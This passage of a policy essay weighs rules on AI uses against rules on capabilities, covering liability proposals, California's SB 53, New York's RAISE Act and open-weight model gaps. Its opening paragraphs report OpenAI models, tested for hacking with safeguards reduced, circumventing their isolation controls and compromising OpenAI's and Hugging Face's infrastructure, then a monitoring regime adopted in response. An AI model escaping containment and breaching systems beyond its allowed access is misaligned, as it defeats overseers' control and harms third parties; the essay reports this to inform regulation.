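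The same document describes an incident that rules on use were never designed to handle. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. The models circumvented the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would find no user who intended the break-in. A court could still consider whether OpenAI had been careless, but it would then be judging how a developer handles a dangerous capability.

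OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company has since required monitoring when it trains its most capable models. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing needed. This is a considerable expense that competitors may not have, which is one argument for making such precautions compulsory.

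### Whether safety is a property of a model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main case against relying on controls inside the model. In their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, they argue that the danger of an output usually depends on its context, which the model often can't see. The malicious part of a phishing email, for instance, may be a link that the sender adds later. They would therefore put most defences elsewhere, such as in email services and web browsers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they add that trying to keep capabilities out of the wrong hands concentrates power in a few companies and leaves society exposed if the restriction fails.

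Anderljung and Hazell accept much of this argument for phishing, but not for outputs that are dangerous in almost any context or harms that later defences can't contain. A screening system that misses one lethal virus in a hundred might not be good enough, even though an email filter that misses phishing messages at the same rate can still be useful.

A small risk of catastrophe can justify restricting a tool, even if the restriction blocks some lawful uses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people make a million lawful uses of a biological design tool each year, worth $100 each, for a total of $100 million. Suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that someone will use it to cause $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. A filter that halved that chance and blocked 1% of lawful uses would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year at a cost of $1 million. It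 would still be worthwhile if the risk were a hundred times smaller.

The weak point is that nobody knows the probability. Someone who thinks the tool adds almost nothing to what an attacker could learn elsewhere will reject the filter, while someone who fears a pandemic will accept one with much greater drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to insist on asking how much danger a model adds. But if the harm is irreversible, waiting for a clear demonstration is a poor way to answer that question.

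### Making developers pay for catastrophic risk

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would use liability to make developers bear the financial risk of that uncertainty. In the 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable. But no company could pay for the worst disasters, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make developers careful enough.

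Weil's solution is for courts to charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe when they decide smaller cases that arise from similar failures. Suppose releasing a model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. If the same weakness is likely to cause ten smaller accidents of $5 million each, courts could add $100 million in punitive damages to each award. The developer would then expect to pay for the whole risk even if the disaster never happened. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that they could pay the damages and insurers would have a reason to check their precautions.

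This is an ingenious answer to the judgment-proof problem, but it would be hard for courts to apply. A jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has suggested that they should seldom reach ten times the compensation. In this example they are 20 times the compensation. Legislators could change some of these rules, but they could not ensure that smaller accidents come before a catastrophe, and the first accident with a pathogen could be catastrophic.

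### What California and New York require

American states have so far chosen lighter duties for developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
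- publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously, and not retaliate against those who do.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The risk has to involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Unlike the EU's code, the California law doesn't include mass persuasion. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation.

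New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. It gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act was due to take effect in January 2027.

SB 53 doesn't set a level of danger above which a developer may not release a model. The developer writes its own limits, and the state can penalise it for breaking them. This makes the law much easier to comply with than a ban, but a company can satisfy it by following a weak framework. A penalty of $1 million is also trivial for a company with revenue of more than $500 million. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers may be more valuable, since governments can learn through them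 about dangers that a prosecutor waiting for a victim would never see.

### How long a restriction lasts

The most serious practical objection to capability rules comes from open-weight models. If anyone can soon download one as capable as the model a company withheld, the restriction only postpones the problem.

In early December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model about six months behind. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the gap was wider for hacking. Defenders may have more time than these gaps if a company gives trusted users a model months before releasing it publicly, or less if a criminal needs only part of what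 the best model can do.

Open-weight models can also weaken the restrictions companies set for themselves. When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it considers whether other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards, because withholding its own model would then achieve less. This is reasonable for one company, but it means the least cautious capable developer can lower the standard for the rest. Google acknowledges that its security recommendations will work only if the whole field adopts them.

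Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* that governments can't keep a capability scarce for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls so quickly. She recommends using the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, develops a similar idea about what to do when limits on capabilities stop working. It groups society's possible responses into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. Markus Anderljung, one of the co-authors, has also argued for capability limits.

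In cybersecurity, restricting access to a model can give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get a comparable one. Suppose defenders use a restricted model to find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Over the next six months, software makers fix 800 of them, and 70% of users install the fixes. When a comparable open-weight model appears, attackers who rediscover these flaws will find 56% fewer openings than they would have without the delay. The delay helps only if defenders can use the restricted model.

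A six-month delay is much less useful in biology, where developing vaccines, stockpiling protective equipment and persuading many countries to screen DNA orders can take years. Governments should therefore start preparing long before a model has dangerous biological capabilities, which are the ones that most need restricting. Some restrictions can also remain in place after a model is released. Anderljung and Hazell note that developers can train models to be bad at tasks that would help wrongdoers, for instance by removing certain material from the training data. Someone who downloaded such a model would have to supply the missing knowledge, which is harder than switching off a filter.

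### Whether rules for media set a precedent

If legislators punish deceptive deepfakes but don't restrict the tools that generate them, AI companies may ask for the same approach to AI that could help create pathogens. "Regulate uses, not technology" is an attractive slogan, and a government that has accepted it once may find it awkward to reject later.

Governments have so far regulated deepfakes and the most capable models separately. California passed its election deepfake laws in 2024 and SB 53, its frontier-model law, a year later. The EU's AI Act contains labelling duties for deepfakes and separate duties for developers of the most capable models. OpenAI (2026) likewise lists deepfakes and frontier-model safety under different headings in its policy agenda. Few people think dynamite should be unlicensed because printers are, and legislators have long treated forgery and explosives differently.

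Court rulings could be a more serious problem, because judges apply principles from one subject to another. If the Eighth Circuit decides in xAI's case that Minnesota's nudification ban restricts speech, developers may cite the ruling against limits on what a model can reveal about weapons. A state defending those limits would still have a much stronger case than California had for its election law. It could point to a danger that counter-speech can't remedy, and a narrow rule on weapon designs would block very little that anyone has a lawful reason to say.

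A badly designed law limiting what AI media tools can generate might do more damage to later safety laws than a law against deceptive use would. A law that made every image generator refuse to depict politicians would probably be struck down in court, annoy millions of users and have no effect on open-weight models. Opponents of restrictions on biological design tools could then cite that failure, even though those tools have far fewer users and access to the physical materials can also be controlled.
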